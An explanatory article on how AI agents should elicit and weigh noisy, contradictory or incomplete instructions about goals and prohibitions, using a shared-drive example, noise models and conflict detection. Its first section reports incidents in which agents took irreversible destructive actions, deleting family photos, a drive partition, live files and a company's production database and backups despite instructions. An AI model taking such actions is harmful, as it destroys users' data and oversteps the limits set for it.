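# How AI agents should handle contradictory, noisy and incomplete answers about goals and prohibitions

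## What an agent has to find out, and how answers go wrong

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a command line, with little supervision between steps. To do what a person wants, it has to know what that is, and for most everyday tasks only the person can tell it. Elicitation means asking a person what a task requires, before or during the work. The agent has to deal with the answers even though they are often flawed. People misread questions, mistype figures, ask for things they cannot have together, and leave out what seems obvious to them or what they have never thought about.

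Engineers long gave learning machines their tasks mainly through a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, or a set of demonstrations to copy. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) objected that people often have to choose both before training begins, when they know least about what would help the machine. They trained an agent alongside a second agent that already knew the task, and the first agent learned to seek information and ask questions without any demonstrations. When working with a person, it did significantly better than the person did alone.

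### Goal, prohibition, stop

A task has three parts that an agent may need to ask about. The goal is the outcome the person wants the agent to achieve. A prohibition is an action or outcome the agent must avoid even if it would serve the goal. The stopping condition determines when the agent must stop, whether or not it has succeeded.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, divides the matter in much the same way. A model that acts on its own must share a "scope of autonomy" with the user. The scope sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects the user will accept (such as money spent or data accessed), and when the model must pause for approval. Every scope needs a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model does nothing until the user confirms a new scope.

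One of OpenAI's invented examples shows how much a reasonable request can omit. A user wants a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, all booked through a saved travel account. The request describes the goal fairly completely but gives no spending limit or deadline for the model to finish. In the recommended reply, the model proposes a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm before it books anything.

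Some mistakes about the three parts are worse than others. An agent that misses the goal usually leaves work undone that someone can still do later. An agent that violates a prohibition cannot undo the violation, and sometimes nobody can repair the damage. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) draws a similar distinction formally for computer programs. Safety properties require that some "bad thing" never happens while a program runs, and liveness properties require that some "good thing" eventually does. The good thing may still happen as long as the run continues, but nothing later in the run can undo the bad thing. The paper also shows how to split a requirement, written as a certain kind of automaton, into one property of each sort.

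Goals mostly behave like liveness properties and prohibitions like safety properties. Goals with deadlines are less clear-cut, because "free the space by Friday" fails permanently if the space isn't free by then, much as a safety property does once it is violated. A stopping condition involves both kinds of property, since it requires the agent to finish eventually (liveness) and to touch nothing afterward (safety).

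The formal point covers only the run and leaves open whether anyone can later restore what the program destroyed. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* describes a successful recovery. Nick Davidov, a developer, asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop, and it deleted 15 years of her photographs. He got them back because Apple's support line told him of a backup feature he had not known about. The AI Incident Database's entry *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* describes a coding tool that wiped a whole drive partition while trying to clear a project cache. The user said that recovery largely failed. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case in which a developer told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The agent followed folder links back to the live files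 and deleted about 48,000 of them, along with the stored history that might have been used to restore them.

These are mostly the users' own accounts, and in all three cases the agent seems to have acted on the wrong folder while trying to do something harmless. OpenAI classes this as an execution error, distinct from misunderstanding the task, which is what happens when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes every file. So the incidents are good evidence of the harm that crossing a limit can cause, but they do little to show that better questions would have prevented it.

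The loss of a database at PocketOS, a small software company, bears more directly on elicitation. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the cloud provider. In an explanation reprinted by Gizmodo, the agent wrote "you never asked me to delete anything" and said it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch and had guessed at something it could have checked. A model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause. The agent's instructions had apparently prohibited destructive commands in git, the system that stores versions of code. Read literally, that prohibition did not cover a call to a cloud provider, although its purpose plainly did.

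Researchers have begun to measure whether agents stay within limits separately from whether they complete the task. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs on underspecified instructions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) argues for scoring coding agents on keeping to the limits users expect as well as on completing tasks.

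### Noise, contradiction and gap

An answer is noisy when chance, inattention or misunderstanding makes it differ from what the person wants. For example, someone might mean "do not delete the March invoices" but leave out the "not". OpenAI uses a forgotten "not" as an example of a message that a model should check before it takes any potentially harmful action.

A contradiction is a set of statements by the person that the agent cannot satisfy together in the current situation. For example, a request for a hotel within five minutes' walk of the office for under £100 a night is coherent, but it becomes a contradiction if every hotel that close costs £160.

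A gap is something relevant to the task that the person has said nothing about. An agent booking a flight may have been told the dates and airports but not whether the traveller would accept a change of planes. Some gaps are unavoidable, because nobody can list everything that matters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the model has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

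People probably leave out prohibitions more often than goals. They usually state the goal because it is the reason they turned to the agent. They state a prohibition only if they foresee the particular way things might go wrong, and few people who want a tidy desktop would think to add that the agent shouldn't delete their photographs.

### A shared drive that is nearly full

Suppose an office's shared drive is running out of space. The person responsible tells an agent to free 200 GB, but not to delete anything from Finance or anything changed in the last year. Freeing 200 GB is the goal, and the two restrictions are prohibitions. The agent finds the following on the drive.

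| Files on the drive | Size | What the person has said |
|---|---|---|
| Old Finance files | 150 GB | Do not delete |
| Other old files, in ordinary folders | 50 GB | Nothing against deleting them |
| Other old files, in a folder shared with another team | 40 GB | Nothing about the shared folder |
| Recent files from outside Finance | 300 GB | Do not delete |

The two prohibitions leave at most 90 GB that the agent may delete, which is 110 GB short of the goal. This is a contradiction, and it takes all three instructions to produce it. Without the Finance rule the agent could free 240 GB, without the rule on recent files 390 GB, and without the target there would be nothing to fall short of. (Such a set, which stops being contradictory if any one statement goes, is a minimal conflict set.)

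The agent also hasn't been told whether it may remove the shared folder. Nor does it know whether to stop at 200 GB or treat that as a minimum, in which case more would be welcome.

The gaps and the contradiction affect one another. Suppose the person gives up the Finance rule. If the shared folder has to stay, exactly 200 GB can be deleted, and the agent must delete all of it to reach the target. If the folder may go, 240 GB can be deleted, so it matters whether the agent stops at the target and which 40 GB it keeps. If the person instead gives up the rule on recent files, an agent with no stopping condition could delete 390 GB, almost twice the target. Even if the agent deletes only the 90 GB that no rule protects and reports the shortfall, it still needs to know whether the shared folder may go, since 40 of those 90 GB are in it.

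An answer may also be noisy. If the person meant 20 GB and typed an extra zero, there is no contradiction, and the ordinary old files are more than enough. The agent has only the person's words and the contents of the drive to go by, so it can't tell a typo from a real conflict between things the person wants. Silence about the shared folder is also hard to interpret. The person may think the answer is obvious, not care, or have forgotten that another team uses the folder.

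### Ways of asking

How an agent asks questions affects which of these faults it encounters. Some early systems asked quite open questions. The learner in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (2016) is told to "store" an object, doesn't know what counts as success, and asks its instructor for the goal. The instructor replies that the blue cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. The learner still doesn't know how to reach that state, so it asks for an action that would make progress. Neither question covers what the learner must leave alone.

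Yes/no questions are narrower. *Your instruction may be crisp, but not clear to me!* (Pramanick, Sarkar and Bhattacharya, 2020) describes a dialogue system for a robot that takes written instructions. When the system is unsure which task the user means, it goes through the candidates, most probable first, with questions like "Do you want me to pick up the cup?" It avoids asking the user to name the task, because a newcomer cannot know the robot's internal list. A yes or no leaves the robot in little doubt about the reply, and if the user rejects every candidate, the robot concludes that it cannot do the task. The paper reports a satisfactory experience for novices, which is encouraging, but only twelve people took part in the study.

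A yes/no question settles only what the agent has thought to ask. "May I delete the folder you share with the other team?" is a good question, but an agent will ask it only if it has noticed that the folder is shared. Asking too often is also a risk. OpenAI warns that requests to confirm trivial steps can get users into the habit of approving everything, after which a "yes" is mostly noise.

Asking people to choose between two options works well when they know what they would mind losing but could not put a figure on it. For example, the agent might ask whether someone would rather lose the old Finance files or an equal amount of recent work. But if the agent offers no way to decline, a person who would accept neither loss has to pick one, and the agent can't tell that answer from a real preference.

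*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) favours free dialogue mainly because the person can raise matters that the agent's designer never foresaw. But the agent must then work out what the words imply. The paper's method keeps a list of possible goals in plain language. After each remark, it prompts a language model to play a person with each goal and estimates how likely that person would be to say it. "I'd like something sweet" is a likelier remark from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles, so cocoa becomes more probable relative to noodles. The list also includes an "unspecified" goal, which represents a person about whom the model knows nothing. If that entry explains a remark best, as with "I'd like something refreshing", the method treats this as a sign that the right goal is missing from the list and proposes new ones.

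Ma and colleagues tried this on grocery shopping and on a simulated household robot. In those experiments a language model also played the customer (a "simulated user"), so the results don't show how well the method would handle real customers' mistakes. Ma and colleagues note that people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they want, and no type of question removes that difficulty.

### Six views of what to do next

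An agent with these answers and a drive that is still nearly full could proceed in six ways, several of which it could combine.

- It can treat each answer as noisy evidence of a stable aim, allow for the errors people tend to make, and act on the aim that best explains what the person said.
- It can look for the statements that clash and hand them back to the person, who decides which of them gives way.
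- It can go on asking for as long as another answer promises to improve the result by more than the question costs.
- It can fill each gap with a sensible default, which OpenAI describes as a "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference, and carry on until someone corrects it.
- It can treat everything the person has not permitted as forbidden, and hold back.
- It can allow that the person may have had no settled answer before the question came, and help them to arrive at one.

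## View one: treat answers as noisy evidence of a stable aim

On the first view, the person wants something definite but sometimes misreports it. The agent treats each answer as noisy evidence about that aim. It compares how likely the answer would be under each possible aim and shifts its belief towards the aims that make the answer more likely, as in the method of Ma and colleagues. The formula that gives these likelihoods is called a noise model.

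The case for this approach is strongest when people often answer wrongly and mistakes do serious harm. An agent that obeys the latest answer can destroy a folder because someone misread a question. Discarding every doubtful answer wastes information, since even a person who is wrong three times in ten is usually right. Weighing the answers avoids both problems. It also lets the agent use what it already knows, such as how seldom people want another team's files deleted, and gives it a probability of being wrong to compare with the harm of a mistake. A 5 per cent chance of being wrong may be fine for moving a file to another drive but far too high for erasing it. The agent can handle contradictory answers the same way, by weighing the evidence on each side.

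Bayes' rule determines how far the belief should move. For a yes/no question about a prohibition, it is simplest to write the rule in odds:

odds of "forbidden" after the answer = odds before × P(answer | forbidden) / P(answer | permitted)

Here P(yes | forbidden) is the chance that the person says "yes, delete it" when they want the folder left alone. The noise models differ in how they calculate the fraction on the right.

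### A fixed error rate

Return to the shared drive that is nearly full. Before asking, the agent puts the chance that the folder shared with the other team is off limits at 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7. It asks, "May I delete the shared folder?" The simplest noise model gives every answer the same chance ε of being wrong:

P(yes | permitted) = 1 − ε, and P(yes | forbidden) = ε

If ε is 0.1, a "yes" is nine times as likely when deletion is permitted as when it is forbidden. One "yes" therefore divides the odds that the folder is off limits by nine, which lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.045. A second "yes" divides the odds by nine again and lowers the probability to 0.005, if the two answers are independent.

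A "no" multiplies the odds by nine. One "yes" and one "no" therefore cancel exactly, and the agent is back at 0.3. Under this model, only the difference between the two counts matters, so three "yes" answers and one "no" have the same effect as two "yes" answers.

The agent may still have learned something about how reliable its user is. Two answers to the same question conflict 18 per cent of the time if the user's error rate is 10 per cent, and 42 per cent of the time if it is 30 per cent. An agent that isn't sure of the error rate should therefore take a conflict as a sign that it is higher, and give less weight to the user's next answer.

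Inattention can produce the same error rate. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a person who either answers carefully or answers at random. If a random answer is right half the time, then someone who answers carefully 80 per cent of the time, and never errs when careful, is wrong 10 per cent of the time. But lapses of attention probably come in stretches, so two answers given during the same lapse may not be independent.

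### Forgotten exceptions

Equal error rates are a poor description of someone who tends to forget exceptions. Such a person readily says "yes, delete the old files" without remembering the one folder that has to stay, but rarely invents a restriction that doesn't exist. The model then needs two error rates:

P(yes | forbidden) = a, and P(no | permitted) = b

Suppose that people say "yes" 90 per cent of the time when deletion is permitted and 30 per cent of the time when it is forbidden. A "yes" now divides the odds that deletion is forbidden by only three. The table compares the resulting chance that the folder is off limits with the chance under equal error rates.

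| Independent answers | Wrong 10% of the time either way | Wrong "yes" 30%, wrong "no" 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| One "yes" | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| Two "yes" | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Three "yes" | under 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Four "yes" | under 0.001 | 0.005 |
| One "no" | 0.794 | 0.750 |
| One "yes" and one "no" | 0.300 | 0.500 |

The agent needs four "yes" answers from the forgetful person to get the assurance that two would give under equal error rates. A "yes" and a "no" also no longer cancel out, because the "no" multiplies the odds by seven, which outweighs the "yes". After hearing both, the agent has more reason to be cautious about the folder than it had before asking.

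These rates are invented, and an agent would have to learn the real ones for its own users. If it assumed a 10 per cent error rate but was talking to the forgetful person, the risk after two "yes" answers would be almost nine times as high as it believed.

### Close calls

In both of those models, the chance of an error is the same whatever is at stake. The Boltzmann model, also known as the logistic or Bradley–Terry model, makes errors more likely when the person cares less about the difference between the options:

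P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Δ is how strongly the person prefers having the folder deleted to having it kept, and is negative if they want it kept. β measures how closely the answers follow the preference. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows, the error rate approaches zero.

Under this model, if someone wants the folder kept just strongly enough to say "yes" by mistake 10 per cent of the time, a person who cares half as much would make that mistake 25 per cent of the time, and one who cares twice as much about 1.2 per cent of the time. That would help with prohibitions, because people would seldom answer wrongly about the things they would most hate to lose.

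People answer inconsistently near a boundary. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) recounts how two other researchers, Lang and Baum, tried to teach a program to recognise handwritten digits by asking people to classify images. The program's queries were typically blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

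However, many mistakes don't depend on how close the options are in value. Someone who misreads "delete" as "archive" will say "yes" no matter how much they value the folder. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that a person who errs at a fixed rate gets easy comparisons wrong as often as hard ones, and so gives some answers that no set of preferences could explain.

The two kinds of error can occur together. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated people whose choice first follows the Boltzmann model and then flips with probability ε. If σ stands for the Boltzmann probability of "yes", the combined formula is:

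P(yes) = (1 − ε)σ + ε(1 − σ)

The error rate now never falls below ε, however much the person cares. If ε is 0.1, someone would approve deleting their only copy of the accounts at least one time in ten. So how far an agent should trust a single "yes" about something irreplaceable depends heavily on whether people err mostly on close calls or mostly through slips.

### Skipped questions and "don't know"

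A person may also decline to choose. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the answerer compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour. It skips the question if the better clip scores below a threshold, and calls a tie if the two scores differ by less than another threshold. The rule for ties carries over to the shared folder:

the person says "I don't mind" if |Δ| < δ

The answer "I don't mind" is informative because it means the person would lose little whether the agent deletes the folder or keeps it. A person who answers "I don't know" may have no idea whether the other team still needs the files, and the loss could be large.

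The agent can treat "don't know" as a third possible answer with its own likelihoods. If people are equally likely to say it whether or not deletion is forbidden, the answer doesn't change the odds. But suppose they say it 40 per cent of the time when the folder is off limits and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, perhaps because off-limits folders more often belong to someone else. A "don't know" then doubles the odds that the folder is off limits, raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.46, so the agent should be more careful.

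### Answers that are wrong in the worst possible way

The models above assign a probability to each error. An adversarial model limits only the number of errors and assumes they occur wherever they do the most damage. This is useful even though few people try to deceive an agent that is tidying their files, because a method that can handle the worst pattern of errors can also handle patterns that nobody foresaw.

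The best-known version is the Ulam–Rényi game, named after the mathematicians Stanisław Ulam and Alfréd Rényi. One player thinks of a number, and the other tries to find it with yes/no questions. Both know that the first player may lie up to an agreed number of times. Finding a number between one and a million takes 20 questions if there are no lies, and at least 25 if one lie is allowed. Over q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. Two numbers can't share a sequence, and only 2^q sequences exist, so a million times (q + 1) can't exceed 2^q. The smallest q that satisfies this is 25.

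By the same argument, if at most one answer is a lie, asking a single yes/no question three times guarantees that the majority answer is right. If at most k answers are lies, asking 2k + 1 times is enough. The agent doesn't need to know how likely a lie is, but it does need a limit on the number of lies, and no one can guarantee such a limit for a tired office worker.

A person who is almost always wrong is as useful as one who is almost always right, as long as the agent knows which it is dealing with. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each answerer a trust value α, which in the case of the folder gives:

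P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ))

α is positive for someone whose answers follow the true preference, near zero for someone whose answers carry no information, and negative for someone who consistently says the opposite. The method learns these trust values and the preferences together, and reverses the answers of anyone whose α is negative.

However, an honest person who wants the folder kept and a contrary person who wants it gone give exactly the same answers, and more data of the same sort cannot distinguish them. Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that reliable answerers outnumber contrary ones. With that assumption, their method found the right interpretation about 99 per cent of the time in synthetic experiments. An agent with one user cannot rely on a majority, so it has to assume from the start that the person means what they say.

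### When repeating the question teaches nothing

The calculation that lowered the risk from 0.045 to 0.005 assumed a second, independent answer. Asking the same person the same question again often won't provide one. If the person mistakenly believes that the other team moved its files out last year, they will say "yes" every time. After the first "yes", a second is certain whether or not the folder is off limits, so the second answer has a likelihood ratio of one and the risk stays at 0.045.

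Even a small amount of such systematic error limits what repeated asking can achieve. Suppose that 2 per cent of people whose folder is off limits are mistaken about this and always say "yes". The probability that the folder is off limits then never falls below about 0.0085, however many times the agent hears "yes". An agent that assumes independent errors would put it at 0.005 after hearing "yes" twice.

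*ABC-Align* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in its simulated data. One source of answers adds fresh random noise to every comparison. A second source has values that are consistently biased in one direction, and the stronger the bias, the more of its answers are wrong. Collecting more answers averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias.

Learning theorists make the same distinction between errors that vary when a question is repeated and persistent errors, which recur each time. Angluin and colleagues call it eminently sensible to repeat a question when independent faults corrupt the answers, as on a bad telephone line. When errors are persistent, repetition isn't enough, and the learner has to ask different questions whose answers bear on one another. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018), which studies how to learn what people prefer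 under different conditions, concludes that in practice a system should never ask a user the same question twice if the user's errors are persistent.

For the shared folder, "Does anyone outside your team open these files?" is a better second question than "Are you sure?" It might reveal the mistaken belief, whereas "Are you sure?" invites the person to consult the same belief again. The best check may be to look at the drive's access log or message the other team, rather than ask that person another question. These checks can fail too, but for different reasons.

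### Learning a whole rule from a fallible teacher

An agent usually needs a rule that covers thousands of files. Learning theorists study how many questions it takes to find such a rule when some answers are missing or wrong. The learner can ask about a single case, such as "Is this file off limits?" (a membership query), or present its whole current rule (an equivalence query). The teacher responds to an equivalence query by accepting the rule or pointing to a case that it gets wrong.

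*Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim, 1994) examines a teacher who answers "I don't know" to a random fraction of questions about single cases, and gives the same reply each time the learner asks about the same case. The paper considers rules that list conditions without using "not" and apply when any one of the conditions is met, such as "A file is off limits if it is in Finance, or if it is both recent and shared."

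With perfect answers, the learner can find the rule's conditions one at a time. It starts with a file that is off limits, say one that is recent, shared, large and encrypted, and asks whether a similar file without one of those properties would still be off limits. If so, it drops that property and continues with the simpler file. When removing any remaining property would make the file allowed, the remaining properties together form one condition of the rule.

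A "don't know" makes that last test inconclusive, because the learner can't tell whether it has reached the end. Angluin and Slonim had the learner also check files with two or more properties removed. If the true condition has at least three fewer properties than the current file, at least six of the files with one or two properties removed must be off limits. The learner misses all six only if the teacher answers "don't know" to every one. If half of all answers are missing, the chance of that is at most one in 64, and checking files with three properties removed as well makes it far smaller.

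When half the answers are missing, the expected number of questions still grows only in proportion to mn², for a rule with m conditions and n possible properties. Presenting whole rules and collecting corrections, without asking about single cases, takes exponentially long. But with three conditions and ten properties, mn² is already 300 before any constant factor, and few people would answer that many questions about a shared drive.

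According to Angluin and colleagues, a variant of the method also handles forgotten exceptions. It allows for one-sided errors, in which the teacher sometimes misses a case that belongs under the rule but never adds one that doesn't. In the drive example, the person might call an off-limits file harmless but would never call a harmless file off limits. Angluin and colleagues themselves studied a harder setting, in which an adversary chooses a limited set of cases and the teacher gets those wrong every time. Rules of the same form can still be learned in a reasonable number of steps.

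All these results assume that the answers about whole rules are correct, so somebody has to check the agent's complete plan and reliably notice any mistake. Angluin and Slonim defend the assumption by supposing that corrections may come from the world, as when a learner makes predictions and then sees what happens. That works for predictions, but an agent that learns from the other team's complaint that a folder was off limits has already deleted it. For prohibitions, the theory is most useful if the person can review a list before the agent acts and the list is short enough to read properly.

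Applied work was slow to take up the problem. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021), which concerns programs that learn a planning problem's constraints by questioning a user, noted that nobody in that field had yet studied errors or omissions in the user's answers. In an experiment reported in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023), a learner needed more questions as the share of wrong answers rose.

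### Simulated teachers, from 2021 to 2026

Most experiments on noisy answers come from preference-based reinforcement learning. In this method, a person watches two short clips of a robot or a simulated body and says which is better. The system learns a reward function from many such choices and trains the robot to score well on it. Since people are slow and expensive, researchers usually have a program make the choices.

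Earlier experiments had mostly used programs that never erred as teachers. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref in 2021 to test learning methods against more realistic ones. It includes one perfect teacher and five with a single flaw each. One follows the Boltzmann model, one flips 10 per cent of its answers, one skips questions, one declares ties, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip. On two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, wrong answers often made the results much worse, but the methods coped well with skipped questions and ties. On a difficult walking task, these even led to better results than perfect answers did.

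That suggests an easy precaution for any agent that asks yes/no questions: let people answer "I don't know" or "it doesn't matter". If they have to guess instead, the agent may get a wrong answer rather than no answer.

RIME (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is designed to find wrong answers and correct them. The system compares each answer with its current reward model's prediction. It learns from answers that roughly fit, sets aside those that fit badly, and reverses those that fit extremely badly. With the paper's settings, it reverses an answer if the model gave it less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. This only works if the model is fairly good to begin with, so the method also trains the reward model before the first question.

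When 30 per cent of answers were wrong, a simulated robot arm trained with RIME pressed a button successfully in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 22 per cent for PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. This robustness depended on asking enough questions. RIME's success rate fell to 39 per cent when Cheng and colleagues gave it half as many answers at the same error rate.

The method was also tested with people. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 judgements in all to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and it learned to do several in a row. Nearly 40 per cent of their judgements disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the same task, far above the 10 per cent in the standard simulation. Some of the disagreement may reflect a different idea of a good backflip rather than error.

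Repairing answers in this way is risky for prohibitions. RIME identifies mistakes by their conflict with what the system already believes, so it can mistake a true but surprising exception for an error. Suppose an agent gives a folder named "temp" one chance in a thousand of being off limits, and the user says "no, don't delete that". If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, Bayes' rule raises the chance only to 0.9 per cent. An agent that acted on the more probable answer would delete the folder against an explicit instruction. To avoid this, it has to weigh how much worse a wrong deletion is than a wasted 40 GB, or assume that people rarely forbid things by accident, which amounts to a much lower error rate for "no" than for "yes".

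More recently, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) questioned whether errors occur at random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, they replaced the fixed chance of a flipped answer, the ε in B-Pref's formula, with a function N of the two things being compared. N might be high when the two clips look alike, or when the system's own reward model can hardly separate them. The second pattern was especially harmful. On a simulated running task with 30 per cent of answers wrong, RIME scored about 473 when the errors were random and about 182 when they fell where the reward model was least certain. With 40 per cent wrong, the scores were about 309 and 2. Methods with no error correction often did as well as RIME or better, and RIME was not the best method in 94 per cent of the comparisons on that task.

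Wrong answers can do little harm when the options are nearly the same. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to teach a system to balance a pole by judging which of two images was better. The model was wrong 46 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, yet the system learned to balance the pole fairly well. When the same share of errors was random, the system failed completely. Most of the model's errors involved nearly identical images, where it hardly matters which one the system takes to be better. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the errors will do.

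Other successors tolerate more wrong answers, usually by using additional information. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that filter out suspect answers for one another, adds a few expert demonstrations, and reports high success on robot-arm tasks with up to 40 per cent of answers wrong. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) learns what the preferred examples have in common instead of fitting each pairwise choice. Its results were stable with up to 20 per cent of answers wrong, whereas competing methods lost as much as 73 per cent of their performance on some datasets. At 40 per cent, every method got worse.

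*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) contains the experiment closest to yes/no questions. It adapts B-Pref's simulated flaws to single verdicts of "good" or "bad" and alters 16 or 28 per cent of the verdicts. With only 50 or 100 verdicts from each of 30 simulated users, a method that pooled verdicts from users with similar tastes generally served them better than methods that learned about each user alone. It largely kept this advantage when the verdicts were noisy. An agent that has heard little from its own user might also start from what similar users permit, although one person's permission to delete a folder does not give the agent permission to delete anyone else's.

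Teaching people how their answers will be interpreted can also make those answers fit the noise model better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that teaching people about a particular model of preference shifted their choices towards it. In everyday use, this could be as simple as explaining that "yes" means permanent deletion, which would prevent errors that no later calculation could correct.

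### Six kinds of noisy answer

People rarely reply to an agent with a bare "yes" or "no", and a noise model helps only once the agent notices that an answer might be wrong. Mirabi, Ofoghi and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Answer Validation Using Noise Identification and Classification in Goal-Oriented Dialogues*, tested this on business planning problems from the public NL4Opt collection. In a typical problem, a farmer has 80 acres and wants to know how much of each crop to plant. One copy of Google's model Gemini 1.5 Flash asked about the goal and the constraints, and another played the client. Across 1,101 dialogues, a third copy replaced about a tenth of the client's answers with six kinds of faulty answers.

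The table gives an invented example of each kind for the shared drive. The last column shows how often the questioner in the experiment reacted by rephrasing its question, seeking clarification or asking the client to confirm.

| Kind of noisy answer | Example | Questioner reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "You can delete anything that's in the" | 64% |
| Too much information | "Yes, delete it. We made it when the office moved, and the lift was broken that week." | 34% |
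| Irrelevant | "Folders are a bit like pigeons." | 61% |
| Contradicts itself or an earlier answer | "Yes, delete it, but make sure it stays there." | 34% |
| Contains a mathematical error | "Delete half of the 40 GB, so 30 GB." | 9% |
| Implausible number | "Free up 200 million GB." | 31% |

The questioner let 59 per cent of the noisy answers pass. Answers with too much information are arguably not errors, since they also contain the correct answer, but excluding them hardly changes the result. The questioner was best at spotting answers that looked broken and worst at spotting fluent answers with wrong figures, which are the ones an agent could most easily act on.

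A noise model can help with figures too. Suppose that one typed number in a hundred has an extra zero, and that the agent, having looked at the drive, thinks a target of 20 GB is ten times as plausible as 200 GB. When the person types "200", the chance they meant 20 is about 9 per cent. That is too low to assume a typo, but the agent has good reason to check, because acting on a typo would delete ten times too much.

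Mirabi and colleagues also tested a separate program that checked each answer against the conversation so far. Gemini 1.5, given instructions and a few examples, caught 64 per cent of the noisy answers. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that they had trained on dialogues from the same experiment, caught 85 per cent, and about 95 per cent of the answers it flagged were noisy. RoBERTa had an advantage because its training data contained the same kinds of artificial error. Gemini had generated these errors to imitate human mistakes, and a human annotator found that 62 of the 1,076 answers meant to be noisy were in fact correct.

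## View two: find the contradiction and hand it back

On the second view, a contradiction is information about the task, and the agent should show it to the person before acting. The person responsible for the shared drive may mean all three instructions and not know that the two prohibitions leave only 90 GB to delete. An agent using a noise model would look for the statement most likely to be wrong, but there may not be one. The person still has to decide which instruction to relax.

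Showing the contradiction also helps if one of the statements is a slip. Someone who typed 200 instead of 20 will probably notice the extra zero when the agent sets the three instructions side by side, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether 200 was a typo.

This view comes from formal methods, which use logic to specify and check programs, and from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to do. *Requirements Interaction Management* (2003), a survey of the second field, explains that engineers have to analyse requirements together as well as singly, because meeting one can make another easier or harder to meet, and the system's surroundings can have the same effect. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, say that engineers must resolve inconsistencies between requirements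 "sooner or later" if the software is to succeed. That leaves some freedom about timing, so the agent can measure folders and list candidates for deletion while it waits for a decision.

The alternative is to trade the wishes off against each other. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) describes a system that could do this for a house buyer. The buyer wants a safe area, a short trip to her parents and the kindergarten, a garden if there is no park nearby, and a price of at most €300,000. The system learns a weight for each wish by asking her to choose between pairs of houses. It then recommends the house with the highest total, even if no house meets every wish.

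That is reasonable for a recommendation, because the buyer can look at the house and refuse it. On the shared drive, the same method could do damage. Suppose the agent gives the target a weight of 5, the Finance rule 4 and the rule on recent files 3. The highest total it can reach is 9, by meeting the target and keeping the Finance rule, and to do that it deletes at least 110 GB of recent work. The person never agreed to this and may find out only after the files are gone.

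### When no plan satisfies everything

A set of statements is satisfiable if at least one possible course of action makes all of them true. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the task of deciding whether a set of statements built from "and", "or" and "not" is satisfiable. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends it to statements that also involve, for example, arithmetic. Programs called solvers handle both.

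The shared drive needs arithmetic. Let f, o, s and r be the number of gigabytes the agent deletes from the old Finance files, the other old files in ordinary folders, the shared folder and the recent files. The contents of the drive set the limits:

0 ≤ f ≤ 150, 0 ≤ o ≤ 50, 0 ≤ s ≤ 40, 0 ≤ r ≤ 300

The person's instructions add three conditions:

- Target: f + o + s + r ≥ 200
- Finance rule: f = 0
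- Rule on recent files: r = 0

The agent can meet any two of these conditions but not all three. If it compared the instructions only in pairs, it would find nothing wrong. Some current systems work this way. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) merges "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task. A language model extracts the separate instructions, and the system looks for conflicts between pairs of them. To save effort, it first considers only pairs of the same type whose contexts overlap. A human audit found that this filter missed 24 incompatible pairs, and a second look at doubtful cases recovered 14 of them. But even a perfect check of every pair would miss a conflict like the one on the drive.

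Testing every larger combination soon becomes impractical. The largest experiment by Huang and colleagues used 140 instructions, which form 9,730 pairs and 447,580 groups of three. A solver avoids this by testing the whole list at once. If the list is satisfiable, it contains no conflict of any size; otherwise, the agent still has to find which instructions conflict.

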